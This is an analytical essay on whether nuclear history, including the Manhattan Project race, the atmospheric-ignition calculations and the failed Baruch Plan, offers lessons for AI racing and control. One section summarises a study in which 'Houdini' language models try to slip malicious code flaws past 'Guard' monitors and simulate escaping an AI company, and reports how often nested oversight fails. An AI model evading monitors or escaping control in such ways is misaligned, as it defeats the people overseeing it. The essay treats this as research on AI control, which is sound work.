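The argument for racing appears in the document that began the British bomb programme. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists working in Birmingham, warned that no shelter could protect people from an atomic bomb. They wrote that if Germany had one, the best reply would be to threaten it with another. They doubted that Britain could decently use the weapon, since it would kill large numbers of civilians, but thought work should start at once. Frisch later explained that the idea was "reasonably obvious", so some German had probably had it too.

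The German army was already funding research in 1939, when the American effort was a committee with little money. By April 1942 a German reactor experiment was producing more neutrons than it absorbed, three months before an American one did. German industry could probably have done the rest of the work needed for a bomb, since Germany spent more on its V-2 rockets than the United States spent on the Manhattan Project. Ord therefore thinks racing was reasonable, even though signs of American work slightly accelerated the German programme.

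But the United States overtook Germany in 1942. According to Walker, German army officials decided early that year that a bomb could not be ready in time to affect the war. The American programme expanded in the autumn, and over the next three years it spent more than a hundred times as much as in the three years before. For most of its existence, the Manhattan Project was therefore racing a country that had stopped trying to build a bomb and never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction.

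Popular histories often say that the race began with a letter Albert Einstein signed in August 1939, warning President Roosevelt about German research. Wellerstein thinks the letter made little difference. It led to the underfunded committee, and the real push came two years later from the British, whose emissary Mark Oliphant persuaded leading Americans that a bomb was feasible. Einstein still regretted signing. He said in 1947 that he "would have done nothing" had he known that the Germans would fail.

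He could not have known that in 1939, but the Allies could have learned it sooner than they did. They did very little spying on the German project until after the Normandy landings in June 1944, which Ord finds puzzling given their efforts to sabotage the heavy water. That November, American investigators following the troops found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb.

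Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, left at the end of 1944. He had joined only to deter Hitler, and had now learned that Hitler would have no bomb. Nobody else is known to have resigned for this reason. In his 1985 essay *Leaving the Bomb Project*, Rotblat recalled that his colleagues' most common reason for staying was scientific curiosity about whether their calculations were right. Some hoped that the bomb would save lives by ending the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers.

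Supporters of an AI race can fairly cite the position in 1940. Frisch and Peierls could not know what the Germans were doing, and underestimating German progress might have left Hitler as the only leader with atomic bombs. An American company or official who is unsure about China's progress in AI can make the same argument. The years from 1942 to 1945 are more useful to critics. People still believed the race was close after it had ended, as they did with the supposed missile gap of the 1950s, and the atomic project continued after its original purpose had gone. By then the money already spent had become a reason to go on. According to Szilard, the politician James Byrnes told him in 1945 that Congress would want to know what it had got for its two billion dollars.

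Both sides describe the same events accurately, but they disagree about which year of that history the present situation in AI resembles. Evidence about Chinese and American laboratories, rather than about Germany, can settle that. The German case does suggest that a government with good reason to race also has good reason to check, early and repeatedly, whether anyone is racing against it.

### The builders' reasons

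Tallarita searched Rhodes's history of the bomb for the reasons its builders gave, and found them "eerily similar" to what AI developers say now. One is that scientific discoveries are inevitable. James Chadwick, who later led the British team at Los Alamos, realised in the spring of 1941 that some country would build a bomb, and said in 1969 that he had taken sleeping pills every night since. Tallarita also lists the fear that an enemy would build one first, the prestige that nuclear weapons give a state, and the difficulty of believing that a catastrophe will happen. Tallarita admits to this last difficulty, having worried about AI since 2015 without changing any important decision because of it.

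Fear of an enemy is the best-supported explanation, because the physicists stated it at the time. Prestige explains why governments wanted bombs after the war better than it explains why Fermi or Frisch worked on one. Inevitability is more doubtful. All five major powers in the war tried to develop the bomb, but only the Americans, working with the British, had one by 1945. Ord thinks individuals such as Oliphant may have moved the date by a year or more. Chadwick was probably right that somebody would have built it eventually, but decisions could still affect who built it and when, and those are most of what people can still decide about AI.

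Common Dreams draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same project, that scientists have considerable influence. They did have considerable influence over whether the bomb worked, but much less over what was done with it. In July 1945 Szilard and 69 colleagues petitioned President Truman not to use the bomb until Japan had heard the surrender terms and had a chance to accept them. The petition went through Byrnes, who opposed it, and never reached the president. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, dismissed many of the signers. Rotblat's departure changed nothing either, though we can't tell from one resignation what fifty would have done.

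The comparison with AI developers fails because many of them say they fear a different kind of danger. Frisch and Peierls were afraid of a German bomb, and a British bomb offered some protection because Hitler might not have used his if he expected one in return. The same reasoning may apply to an AI that a hostile government would use as a weapon, but it does not apply to an AI that escapes its makers' control, which is what many of the developers Tallarita has in mind say they are worried about. Such a system would be dangerous whoever built it, and building another one first would not deter it. A developer who gives this danger as a reason to race has to show that their own laboratory would keep control where a rival's would not, and the Manhattan Project is no evidence for that.

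## Did the Manhattan Project calculate the odds of igniting the atmosphere?

The Manhattan Project's scientists did fear that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere, a danger that would have been the same whoever built the bomb, and they did calculations to assess it. In the popular version of the story, they put the chance at about three in a million and went ahead because this was just below the limit they had agreed on. That probability and limit come from a magazine article published fourteen years after the first test.

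### Teller's question

In July 1942 Robert Oppenheimer met a small group of theorists at Berkeley to discuss the design of a bomb. The group included Hans Bethe, Edward Teller and Emil Konopinski, according to *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023). They were already thinking about a hydrogen bomb, in which the heat of an atomic bomb would make nuclei of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, fuse and release energy. Teller asked whether the same heat might make the nitrogen in the air fuse.

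Oppenheimer was alarmed enough to take a train to Michigan to see Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, at his lakeside holiday home. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* dates the trip to July 1943, but *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) puts it in the summer of 1942, which fits the date of the Berkeley meeting. Compton later recalled agreeing with Oppenheimer that only further experiments could confirm that the air would not ignite.

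Meanwhile, Bethe did a first calculation. He described it in a 1991 interview, which the science journalist Horgan published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Bethe found ignition "incredibly unlikely" and soon persuaded Teller, then Oppenheimer when he got back. Konopinski later did more thorough calculations at Los Alamos. According to Bethe, Compton saw none of this work and so never stopped worrying.

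Before the first atomic test, Trinity, on 16 July 1945, Enrico Fermi jokingly offered to take bets on whether the atmosphere would catch fire. When the flash lasted longer than expected, James Conant, one of the project's senior administrators, briefly thought it had. Bethe told Horgan that he had worried instead that the bomb's initiator, which he had helped design, would not work.

The fullest surviving calculation is Los Alamos report LA-602, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, by Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller. They finished it in August 1946, thirteen months after Trinity, so it cannot be the document used to clear the test. Konopinski and Teller seem to have written an earlier report in 1943, and Bethe said the question was settled before the test. LA-602 probably uses similar reasoning to the earlier work, but nobody can be sure it is the same.

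### Why the air does not burn

When two nitrogen nuclei fuse, the most favourable outcome is a magnesium nucleus and a helium nucleus:

¹⁴N + ¹⁴N → ²⁴Mg + ⁴He + 17.7 MeV

An MeV, or million electronvolts, is a unit of energy used for single particles. This reaction releases 17.7 MeV, about four million times what a carbon atom gives off when it burns. Nitrogen nuclei rarely fuse because they all have a positive charge and repel one another. To get close enough to fuse, they have to collide at very high speeds, so the gas has to be extremely hot.

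Suppose a bomb has made a pocket of air that hot. Some nuclei fuse, and the fragments fly off and heat the nuclei around them. Those nuclei pass some of the energy to the electrons in the gas. The electrons swerve as they pass the nuclei and give off x-rays, which escape because air is transparent to them. Fusion therefore heats the pocket while radiation cools it, and the fire can spread only if the heating is faster. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller compared the two rates in what they called the safety factor:

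safety factor = rate of energy loss ÷ rate of energy production

A value below 1 would mean the reaction could sustain itself. At a value of 2, the gas loses energy twice as fast as fusion supplies it, so the reaction dies out.

Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists deliberately exaggerated the danger. They assumed that every reaction released the full 17.7 MeV. In one version of the calculation, they also assumed that any two nuclei that touched would fuse, however slowly they were moving. In a second, more realistic version, slow nuclei fused much less often because of their electrical repulsion. In both versions, the losses were larger than the gains at every temperature.

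The margin shrinks as the gas gets hotter. The body of the report mentions a margin of only about 2.5 in discussing temperatures near 10 MeV, or more than 100 billion degrees, and the abstract gives a minimum of about 1.6 just above that temperature. But no bomb then planned could have heated enough air that far. The hot region has to be large, because otherwise the fragments carry their energy out of it. According to the report, heating a sphere of air 57 metres in radius to 10 MeV would take the complete fission of about 1.5 million kilograms of bomb material, whereas the Trinity bomb fissioned about one kilogram.

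Another effect would help prevent a bomb of that size from igniting the atmosphere. In a very large fireball, x-rays would hit electrons before escaping and, on average, gain energy from them. More of the heat would then turn into radiation, leaving less to sustain the reaction. Physicists call this process inverse Compton scattering, after Arthur Compton, whom Oppenheimer had visited and who had won a Nobel Prize for his work on how light scatters.

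The abstract calls a chain reaction in air "impossible", but on the last page the physicists say only that it would be "unreasonable to expect" the reaction to spread. They admit a "distant probability" that the air might burn in some less simple way that they had not analysed. They add that even a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might cause worldwide harm through shock and radioactive contamination. They thought more work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

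That work followed in the early 1950s. According to Wiescher and Langanke, the worry had persisted as the bombs grew, and Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure the reactions. For security reasons, the experimenters were not told directly why anyone wanted the data. They found that nitrogen nuclei fuse less readily than the report had assumed. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, two physicists at the Livermore weapons laboratory, examined what it would take to ignite the oceans. They calculated that ignition would require both a bomb of 20 million megatons and twenty times as much deuterium as seawater contains.

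### Where "three in a million" came from

The novelist Pearl Buck first published the figure in 1959, in an article about a conversation with Compton for *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reprints the passage. According to Buck, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the earth had been more than about three in one million, and calculation then put it at "slightly less". Buck paraphrases Compton in this passage, though she quotes him directly elsewhere in the article.

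There are several reasons to doubt Buck's account. The science writer Philip Ball points out in Nautilus that many of Buck's quotations match Compton's 1956 memoir, *Atomic Quest*, almost word for word, and wonders how much of the interview took place. A calculation with such uncertain inputs is also unlikely to have landed just under the limit. And LA-602 contains no probability. Its safety factor is a ratio of two rates, so a value of 1.6 doesn't correspond to any particular chance of disaster. David Hawkins, the project's official historian, also described the result as a ratio in 1947, writing that losses would exceed production "by a reasonable factor".

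Nobody has produced a wartime document that gives a probability of ignition or sets a limit on it. Compton may have said something like what Buck reported, since by Bethe's account Compton was still worried and had not seen the calculations. If he did, the remark is evidence of what he believed in 1959, but only weak evidence of how anyone made decisions in 1945.

The figure became widely known after 1975, when the radiation physicist Horace Dudley repeated it in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* to warn that nuclear explosions might still destroy the planet. Bethe replied that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton. He wrote, "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible."

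Bethe had been less categorical soon after the war, when Time reported him telling a Senate committee that it "seems extremely unlikely" that atomic bombs could ignite the air or the sea. Teller wrote to Fermi in October 1945 that there was "not the remotest possibility" of a hydrogen bomb doing so, but thought that the risk had been greater at Trinity, because the physicists had then been extrapolating further from what they knew. So Bethe was right about the physics, but "simply impossible" overstates how firmly this was known in 1945.

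Percy Bridgman, a physicist and expert on high pressures, objected to the kind of reasoning that Buck describes. In early 1946, before the first underwater test, he wrote to Bethe that the case for running "even the slightest risk of such a colossal catastrophe" looked very weak to an outsider. He mainly feared that the public would turn against science if it learned that physicists had been careless.

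Buck's story overstates the physical danger by leaving a small chance that the world would have ended. The error that matters for AI is its false reassurance about the scientists, who in the story set a strict limit in advance and checked that they had met it.

### The Compton constant

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and three of his students named the "Compton constant" after this story. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the probability that powerful AI will escape human control. Tegmark told reporters that companies building superintelligence need to calculate this probability, and that it was "not enough to say 'we feel good about it'", according to PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*. He hoped that a figure agreed between companies would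 create political pressure for safety measures.

The paper calls the story "apocryphal", but its next sentence treats the estimate as the reason Compton supported the Trinity test. It also gives the figure as three in 100,000, ten times Buck's. Horgan had changed Buck's figure to one in three million, and *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, a news report on the proposal, repeats that figure as fact. The highest of these figures is ninety times the lowest. Nobody seems to have noticed the discrepancy, which suggests that the argument depended little on the number.

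The paper's method is more careful than its history. It pits language models against each other in games between a "Houdini", which tries to get around oversight, and a "Guard", which tries to prevent this. In one game, for example, Houdini hides a malicious flaw in a computer program and Guard has to spot it. The researchers rate both sides on the Elo scale used in chess. If their ratings are *G* and *H*, then

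chance that Guard wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)).

Guard has an even chance of winning when the ratings are equal, and one chance in eleven when it is 400 points behind. The researchers then model a chain of oversight, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks the next. Every check has to succeed, so the researchers multiply the chances. If three checks each succeed 90% of the time, the whole chain succeeds 73% of the time.

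They estimated how often the best chain would succeed against a model 400 points above the first Guard in general ability. The estimated success rates were 51.7% for a debate game, 13.5% for the party game Mafia, 10.0% for hidden flaws in code and 9.4% for a simulated escape from an AI company. Even the debate result is poor, since a judge picking sides at random would be right half the time.

These success rates come from games rather than the oversight of real systems. The models pretended to escape because someone had told them to, and Engels and colleagues acknowledge that this differs from actually escaping. They say their formula would estimate the Compton constant once researchers applied it to more realistic settings. The news coverage also gave Tegmark's own estimate of 90%, which these experiments cannot establish.

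They also point out that people may run the risk more than once. If each round of oversight has the same chance *p* of failing for good, and a round takes place every *τ* years, the time until the chance of keeping control falls to one half is

*t* = *τ* × log(½) ÷ log(1 − *p*).

With one round a year, the cumulative risk reaches 50% after about 69 years if each round carries a 1% risk, and after between six and seven years if each carries a 10% risk. This assumes the rounds are independent, but the ignition case shows they may not be. If the laws of physics rule out ignition, repeating a test adds no danger. Likewise, a flaw in an oversight method could be present in every round or in none.

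The proposal doesn't need the Compton story. Engels and colleagues cite better precedents for asking companies to meet a numerical limit, such as American targets of less than one fatality per 100,000 hours for aircraft and less than one damaged core per 10,000 years for nuclear reactors. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) raises the question of acceptable risk with a hypothetical taxi driver who offers to jump a rising bridge to save five minutes, at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. The passengers' reason to refuse doesn't depend on what happened in 1945.

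The anecdote suggests that experts once put a trustworthy probability on a catastrophe that had never happened. Producing such a number is the hardest part of the proposal, and the history gives no evidence that it can be done. Engineers can estimate the risk of an aircraft or reactor accident partly from how often the components fail, but there is no such record for superintelligence. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports estimates of the chance of catastrophe from AI that run from 10% to 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, thinks such a catastrophe is much less likely than nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton, whose own range is 10% to 20%, says that anyone who gives such a figure is "really just making a wild guess". A figure that companies agreed on would not be any better founded.

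### Cegłowski's contrast

The programmer Maciej Cegłowski used the same episode against AI alarm in a talk published on Idle Words as *Superintelligence* (2016). He dates the question to 1945, three years too late, but he names the correct nuclear reaction and says that the physicists found "a satisfactory margin of safety", which is much closer to LA-602 than Buck's account is. He says they could trust their prediction because the laws of nuclear reactions were straightforward and fairly well understood. The argument he then turns to, that a machine might rapidly make itself far more intelligent than people, depends on premises for which there is no equivalent of the physicists' equations, such as that any AI will want to improve itself.

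Cegłowski is right about the difference, though he overstates how much the physicists knew. They understood the general physical laws but had never measured the reaction they were worried about. But they could still work out an upper limit. Even if every pair of nuclei that touched fused, the fire would go out. Nobody knows of a similar limit on how fast an AI could improve or how well it could deceive its overseers.

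But this undermines confident reassurance as much as confident alarm. If the physicists of 1942 had lacked laws to work with, they could not have concluded that the bomb was safe to test. By Buck's account, Compton said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity. Someone who took that view would want the missing theory before the test, even if the prediction of disaster was doubtful.

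LA-602 offers AI companies a different precedent from the one Tegmark took from Buck. It examines whether the disaster could happen if every uncertain quantity were as bad as it could plausibly be, then lists what the analysis might have missed. A comparable argument for an AI system would assume that the system was trying to escape and show that it would fail. But at a gap of 400 points, the system would usually succeed in three of the four games that Engels and colleagues studied.

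## Does the history of nuclear control show that AI can be controlled?

Once the bomb had worked, the main danger shifted from the bomb igniting the air to rival governments having it. Many people who write about AI believe that governments brought this danger under control and could do the same with AI. Maness (2026) makes that claim in the title *Nuclear Weapons Policy Taught Us How to Control Existential Technology*. In the usual story, the destruction of Hiroshima in August 1945 shocked the great powers into acting, and some people conclude that AI needs a similar shock. In *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?*, Garton Ash (2026) cites a paper from the think tank Chatham House arguing that global coordination on AI will take a major crisis. He thinks even this is too hopeful, because companies are competing for profit and the United States and China for power.

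The bombing of Hiroshima did not bring nuclear weapons under control. Governments took twelve years to set up the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and another eleven to agree on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Meanwhile, the number of nuclear weapons rose from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 in 1959. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, Röhrlich, who has written a history of the IAEA, calls the story that Hiroshima led to control "too simple". Röhrlich also says that several leading figures of the early nuclear age thought they could not stop the weapons from spreading.

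### The Baruch Plan

Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, studied the years from 1944 to 1951 for lessons about AI and similar technologies. In their account, the idea of international control is older than the bombing of Hiroshima. Niels Bohr proposed it to President Roosevelt in August 1944 and left believing he had made an impression, but Roosevelt mainly thought that Bohr might be a security risk.

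In March 1946 advisers to the US State Department, including Robert Oppenheimer, produced a detailed plan for nuclear control, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. A United Nations authority would own the world's uranium and carry out all nuclear work that had military uses, because the advisers did not think inspections alone would be enough. Governments would keep safer activities, such as running power stations. The authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that no country would be left with all of them if the arrangement collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs in stages. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the plan relied more on openness and cooperation than on immediate punishment.

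President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American proposal. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's report and changed it. In June he told the UN's new atomic energy commission that its members were there "to make a choice between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams 2005). Under his plan, violators would face swift punishment that no country could veto. The plan would begin with a survey of Soviet resources, and the United States would keep its bombs until the end of the process.

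Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy them within three months of the treaty taking effect, and the veto would stay. Each side was asking the other to give up its main advantage first. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, said the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, American ignorance of its research and of its uranium, and that Baruch wanted to see both before deciding "whether we want to continue to play the game". In December ten countries voted for Baruch's plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which was enough to block it.

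Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that a better negotiator would have succeeded. They call the failure of the talks "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. After August 1945 Stalin was committed to building a bomb, and he did not want foreign inspectors in the Soviet Union. Many American officials wanted to keep the bomb because the United States had too few soldiers to defend Europe without it. By the middle of 1946 both governments were negotiating largely for propaganda.

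Even if both sides had negotiated sincerely, inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown them which Soviet sites to bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any scheme that gave the United States enough information without seeming to threaten the Soviet Union's existence. They point out that this is a single case, and that historians know much more about the American side than the Soviet one.

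The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, which surprised most American planners. In one war plan, planners had assumed that the American monopoly on the bomb would probably last until 1956. General Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union lacked good uranium and described its industry, compared with America's, as "an oxcart-versus-automobile situation". The United States responded to the Soviet test by developing the hydrogen bomb.

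### What governments did agree on

The IAEA grew out of President Eisenhower's 1953 speech "Atoms for Peace" and opened in 1957. Its statute required it to spread the peaceful use of atomic energy and to ensure, as far as it could, that nobody used its help for military purposes. It owned no mines and had no power over existing arsenals. Röhrlich writes that Eisenhower's proposal was also an attempt to make nuclear technology respectable despite its risks and to draw attention away from its military side. Governments could accept an agency that offered them reactors and asked relatively little in return. In Röhrlich's account, they chose the controls they were willing to accept rather than the most foolproof ones.

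An AI agency modeled exactly on the IAEA would therefore promote AI around the world while checking some of its uses. People who want an agency to slow AI down may be thinking of the Acheson-Lilienthal authority, which was proposed but never created.

The superpowers also found it difficult to agree on inspections. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that in early 1963 their disagreement over a ban on all nuclear tests came down to how many inspections to allow on each other's territory every year. The Soviet Union offered two or three, and the United States wanted at least seven. That summer they banned tests in the air, in space and under water, which each side could detect from a distance, and went on testing underground.

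Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire any and to accept IAEA inspections. In return, they could have peaceful nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers promised to negotiate towards disarmament. In a 2025 study that Hatz reviews, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the treaty became possible only when the two superpowers could destroy each other and both stood to gain from stopping other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons.

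In 1963 President Kennedy feared that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them now. The Non-Proliferation Treaty probably deserves some of the credit, but nobody can say how much, since American protection and the expense of a bomb also discouraged countries from building one. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea left it. The treaty also did little to restrain the arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union, which first agreed to limit long-range missiles in 1972, twenty-seven years after Hiroshima.

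This record does show that bitter rivals can agree on limits, but they did so after building enormous arsenals, and mostly on things that each could check from outside. To stop a dangerous AI system before anyone builds it, governments would need to agree on limits early, which they failed to do in 1946.

### The missile gap

Rivals also need to know what the other side has, and American officials repeatedly got this wrong. They thought Germany was close to a bomb when it wasn't, then underestimated how close the Soviet Union was to one. In the late 1950s they overestimated the threat again.

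In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, on a rocket designed to carry a warhead to another continent. American intelligence agencies predicted that it might have hundreds of such missiles within a few years. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged these fears by boasting, and Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on the "missile gap". Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on American nuclear war plans, later recalled that the head of the country's bomber command put the Soviet total at 1,000 in August 1961. A month later, a new estimate based partly on satellite photographs put it at four, while the United States had about forty.

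Kennedy's government nevertheless deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, partly because of the false estimate, but also because the air force wanted missiles anyway and no president wished to look weak. The estimate helped make the United States seem to be losing a race it was winning. The online essay *Are you really in a race?* compares this mistake with the one made during the war, which it calls an "atomic gap".

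Groves underestimated the Soviet bomb program as badly as the air force overestimated Soviet missiles. People who want the United States to race China in AI should therefore have to show how close China is, and so should people who think there is plenty of time. Satellites corrected the missile estimate within a few years. They cannot photograph an AI model's capabilities, but outsiders can test the models that companies release.

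### What 43 studies took from nuclear history

Hatz reviewed what scholars had learned about AI from the nuclear case. She searched two large academic databases, a preprint server and the web for works in English that combined nuclear terms such as "arms control" and "IAEA" with "artificial intelligence", and followed up their references. She included works that were mainly about the risks or governance of AI and drew explicitly on nuclear history or theory. She excluded those that made no recommendations, engaged too little with a nuclear case, or were only proposals to extend existing law to AI weapons. That left 43 works, which fall into four groups.

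One group of papers covers the early years of nuclear technology, from the discovery of fission to the failure of the Baruch Plan. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude from that failure that a plan that makes one country's lead permanent will look unfair to its rivals. Zaidi and Dafoe are somewhat encouraged that governments discussed such a radical plan at all.

A larger body of work is about strategy between rival powers. Most scholars in this area do not think the term "arms race" fits AI as a whole, because AI has so many civilian uses. In a mathematical model by Stafford and colleagues, spending more on safety can increase the danger, because it encourages competitors to release less mature systems sooner. Competition is especially dangerous when the competitors are almost level.

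The works on international agreements repeatedly discuss verification, or how each side could know that the other was complying. Baker (2023) thought verification would be manageable if inspectors focused on computer chips, much as nuclear inspectors track uranium. The last group of works covers domestic safety rules, such as licensing, compulsory insurance and accident reporting. These works are the most optimistic, because nuclear regulators and aviation authorities already have working versions of such rules. LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, also argue that governing AI domestically is the more urgent task.

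Hatz concludes that the analogy is valuable even where the two technologies differ. It provides concepts such as deterrence, identifies failed policies to avoid, and makes bold proposals easier to discuss. A difference can also be instructive if it shows that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI.

This is a fair account of how scholars use the comparison, but Hatz selected works in a way that favours the conclusion. A paper that dismissed the analogy without studying a nuclear case, or without recommending anything, would not have qualified. None of the three benefits is evidence that control will work. The Acheson-Lilienthal scheme may help people to imagine an international monopoly over advanced AI, but governments rejected it.

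### An agency, a crash programme and a threat of sabotage

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, cited the IAEA to the US Senate as a successful precedent. Most of the works Hatz reviews on using the IAEA as a model for AI stress the model's limits. The IAEA has had trouble enforcing its rules, software is harder to track than uranium, and private companies do most of the work on AI. A narrower agency that set standards and inspected large data centres might avoid some of these problems, but governments would still have to let it in.

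The 2024 congressional commission's proposal for an AI Manhattan Project has had more support from officials. Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2", and his department wrote in an online post, quoted in Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?*, that "THE UNITED STATES WILL WIN". The precedent shows that a government can build a difficult weapon quickly. But the South China Morning Post points out that Washington owned the original project, and calls today's American government a "mere tenant" of the technology companies. Poneman (2024) also thinks it is too late for any government to monopolise AI, because the expertise and money are in private hands (*Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*).

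Another difficulty is that the original Manhattan Project gave the United States a monopoly for only four years, and less power than it expected. Secretary of State James Byrnes turned to international control at the end of 1945 partly because the bomb was not helping him in talks with the Soviets. Dario Amodei has suggested that the first country to build superintelligence could enjoy an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of America's position after the Soviet collapse. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* calls this a mirage and argues that a race would leave the country less safe, as the nuclear race did. Amodei's supporters can reply that AI may help to design better AI, whereas bombs do not help to design better bombs, and the history of the 1940s cannot settle whether they are right about AI.

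Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published a strategy in 2025 that relies on threats instead. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, in which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it in return. In Hatz's summary, each power would leave its AI infrastructure open to attack, so any country that tried to dominate the others with superintelligence could expect them to sabotage the attempt.

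Despite the borrowed name, threatening sabotage differs from nuclear deterrence in an important way. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate for an attack that everyone would notice, whereas a country threatening sabotage has to discover a secret project and stop it before it succeeds. Sabotage is closer to the preventive strike on the Soviet bomb programme that several American generals wanted between 1945 and 1949, and that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, a famous pacifist, publicly discussed.

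Zaidi and Dafoe give several reasons why the United States never attacked. The public was tired of war, the country had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947, and planners did not know where the Soviet facilities were. They also expected an attack to start a general war in which the Soviet army would occupy much of Europe. Many officials were so sure of the American lead that they opposed a programme to detect Soviet tests. A threat of sabotage would need much better intelligence than the United States had then. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (Goldstein, 2026) discusses a June 2026 report in which Anthropic says that the computing runs that produce new models are far easier to hide than missile silos. If so, saboteurs as well as treaty inspectors would have trouble finding them.

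### Mistakes about history and disagreements about AI

Some arguments over these proposals rest on mistakes about nuclear history. Governments did not respond to Hiroshima in a unified way, but several scholars cited by Hatz assume that they did. These scholars doubt that an IAEA for AI is possible because governments disagree about the risks of AI. Other critics say that nuclear technology, unlike AI, has a clear line between peaceful and dangerous uses. Röhrlich answers that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons were disputes about where that line was. Both mistakes make AI look harder to control, compared with nuclear technology, than it is.

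Other retellings misjudge why control failed. *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), an essay about AI and the Baruch Plan, concludes that the best people can negotiate "in the best faith" and still achieve nothing. That may be true, but the talks of 1946 are a poor example of it. *Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, says the plan failed because countries resist giving up sovereignty even for humanity's good. Stalin did resist, but he also objected that he would have to reveal his secrets while the Americans kept their bombs. A new treaty could address that objection by having both sides make concessions at the same time.

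Even with the history corrected, the two technologies differ in several ways. Governments funded and controlled nuclear technology in its first decades, whereas companies develop most AI. A country either has a nuclear weapon or does not, and even a crude one changes how others treat it. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, by contrast, describes the value of AI as a matter of degree, so it would be hard to say which countries count as AI powers. Zaidi and Dafoe add that more bombs bring little benefit once a country can survive an attack and strike back, and they see no point at which more AI would stop being useful.

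Rebecca Gibbons thinks writers have neglected three parts of the comparison: command, safety and the Manhattan Project label. On command, nuclear history is a poor model. Most Americans are uncomfortable that the president alone can order a launch, some members of Congress want to change this for first use, and some other nuclear states require more than one person to make the decision. Nuclear history also has no parallel to the release of such a powerful technology to the public. On safety, Zaidi and Dafoe point out that bombs and power stations do not learn or adapt, so their accidents are probably easier to prevent than those involving AI. The Manhattan Project label leads people to think about winning, whereas Gibbons wants the government to have more time to deal with the dangers.

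Adam Tooze objects to the Manhattan Project comparison on economic grounds. The bomb's makers were not trying to satisfy investors, whereas AI is funded through "trillionaire greed, junk bonds" and financial engineering. A government that wanted to halt AI would therefore have to contend with shareholders and lenders as well as a foreign rival. Tooze also complains that such comparisons console people, who talk more about the Manhattan Project than about Hiroshima and Nagasaki. This complaint fits political speeches better than scholarship, where the failure to agree on international control of atomic weapons in 1946 is a favourite example.

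Another reason to be wary of reassuring accounts of arms control is that some of the experts who shaped it had conflicts of interest. *Strange Stability* (Matias, 2026) describes a book of the same name by the historian Benjamin Wilson, who found that some Cold War experts campaigned for arms control in public while working privately for weapons makers. Their advice could still have been right, but Wilson's finding is a reason to ask who pays today's experts, particularly when companies building advanced AI also propose the rules for it.

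### Ferguson's case for a treaty

In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), the historian Niall Ferguson makes the fullest recent case for learning from the Cold War. He compares the American lead in AI to the atomic monopoly of 1945 to 1949, and argues that tension over Taiwan, which makes nearly all of the most advanced chips, could lead to something like the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. China might try to take control of the chip supply before the United States could use its lead in a cyberattack. Ferguson wants the two governments to skip the crisis and go straight to agreements like those that followed it. They would limit their own competition and together keep the most dangerous models away from everyone else, as the superpowers did with nuclear weapons. He also wants AI companies to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public.

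Ferguson does not claim that fear alone brings control, and he admits that the Soviets would not discuss limits until they had caught up. He expects China to behave differently because it is behind and so has reason to fear an American attack. But the Soviet Union was also behind in 1946 and had the same reason to fear an attack, yet it refused inspections and built a bomb.

He replies that Truman's government showed striking restraint and today's American leaders show much less, so China has more to fear than Stalin did. The restraint was real, but it came partly from having few bombs and not knowing where to drop them. More fear might also lead China to hide its work instead of opening it to inspectors. Ferguson's case is stronger if the two countries are nearly level, or soon will be, because the nuclear agreements that lasted were made when neither side could hope to win.

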